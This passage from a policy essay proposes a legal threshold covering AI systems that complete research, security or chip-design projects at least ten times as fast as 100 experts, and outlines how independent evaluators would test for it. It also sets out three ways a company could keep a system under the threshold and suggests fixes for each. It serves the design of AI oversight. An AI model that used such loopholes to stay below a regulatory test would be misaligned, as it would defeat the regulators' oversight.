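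| Limit on perplexity | Prediction of unseen text | None | No |

Moving a model to chips that run it ten times as fast, or running a million copies of it instead of one, doesn't change its perplexity or the number of operations used to train it. But either change could turn a system that is slower than a laboratory into one that is much faster.

To connect perplexity to a speed factor, testers would need projects that groups of people had already completed in a known time. They would give the same projects to models with different perplexities and different amounts of reinforcement learning, and record how many chips and copies each model used. Anthropic wants companies to publish figures on their computing power, which would help outsiders estimate how many copies a company could run.

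Suppose such a study found that every ten points on the capability index doubled the speed factor. At 6.9 points a year, the speed factor would grow by about 60% a year even if perplexity stayed fixed. Under a limit imposed when the factor was 4, it would pass 10 in about two years. The ten-point figure is invented, and nobody has yet done the study that could measure it.

### A draft clause

Until someone does, a law can use speed directly. Filling in the template for comparing an AI with a group gives a clause like this:

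*A system is covered if, in AI research, computer security or chip design, it completes at least half of the test projects without human help. Its results must be at least as good as those of 100 experts who work on the same project full time for three months, using tools on public sale on January 1, 2026. It must deliver those results at least ten times as fast as the experts.*

Being ten times as fast means finishing within about nine days, so the projects can't include more than a few days of unavoidable waiting. A factor of 10 is also the most that 100 reviewers can keep up with if checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, so the factor should be lower where checking takes longer.

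Outpacing the experts in one field is enough to trigger the clause, because an AI that outpaces 100 security experts is dangerous even if it can't design chips. A company that claims to have built ASI should have to meet a much broader test. The group of experts is small so that testers can afford to time it. With four projects in each of three fields, the 12 groups would cost about $94 million in wages at $150 an hour.

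The fixed date for tools prevents a loophole. If the experts could use the newest tools, a company could lower its newest model's speed factor by selling them a slightly older version. If the older version made the experts five times as fast, a speed factor of 11 would fall to 2.2. OpenAI's idea of loosening the limits as people become more capable has the same weakness if people become more capable by using AI.

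Independent evaluators working inside each company could run the test, while a government agency kept the projects and the human results secret. Anthropic already plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams' access. Evaluators should test each model before the company starts using it for its own research, because waiting for a public release would miss months of internal use. They should test it again after further reinforcement learning, or when the company gives it better tools or many more chips. If pretraining loss falls by an unusually large amount, they should prepare early.

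Safeguards should apply from a measured speed factor of 5, because a measurement that times only one group can be off by a factor of about 2. The AI can work on all 12 projects at once, so each round of testing would take about 18 days. Any project it hasn't finished by then has a speed factor below 5.

### Three ways to stay below the threshold

Suppose a company has a system that would finish each security project in eight days, which is a speed factor of 11. The company could avoid the clause without making the system less capable.

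| What the company does | Time per project | Speed factor | Why the clause doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the system among five subsidiaries | 25 days | 3.6 | Each part is too slow |
| Adds 12 days of approvals | 20 days | 4.6 | The whole process is too slow |
| Has an engineer do the last step | 8 days | 11 | The system had human help |

In the first case, the company might run 10,000 copies of its AI and give 2,000 to each subsidiary. Each subsidiary would pass the test honestly, and the company could put the copies back to work together the next day. To prevent this, the definition of "system" has to include every copy and every model that the company controls or could easily combine.

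In the second case, an employee has to approve the work at four stages and takes three days each time. After the test, the company cuts each approval to five minutes. The Act's wording about systems that someone could "easily" modify would cover an AI whose only limit is a delay that the company can remove. But some approvals are real safety checks, and a law shouldn't discourage them. The regulator could measure the speed without the approvals, treat the system as covered, and then accept the approvals as one of the required safeguards. The company would need permission to shorten them.

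The third case is a loophole created by the words "without human help". Removing them would make the clause cover a chip company whose thousand engineers use AI to outpace 100 experts. A better rule would allow help from up to five people. In nine days, five people can supply only about 0.5% of the working time of 100 experts over three months, so if they and the AI matched the experts, nearly all of the speed would come from the AI.
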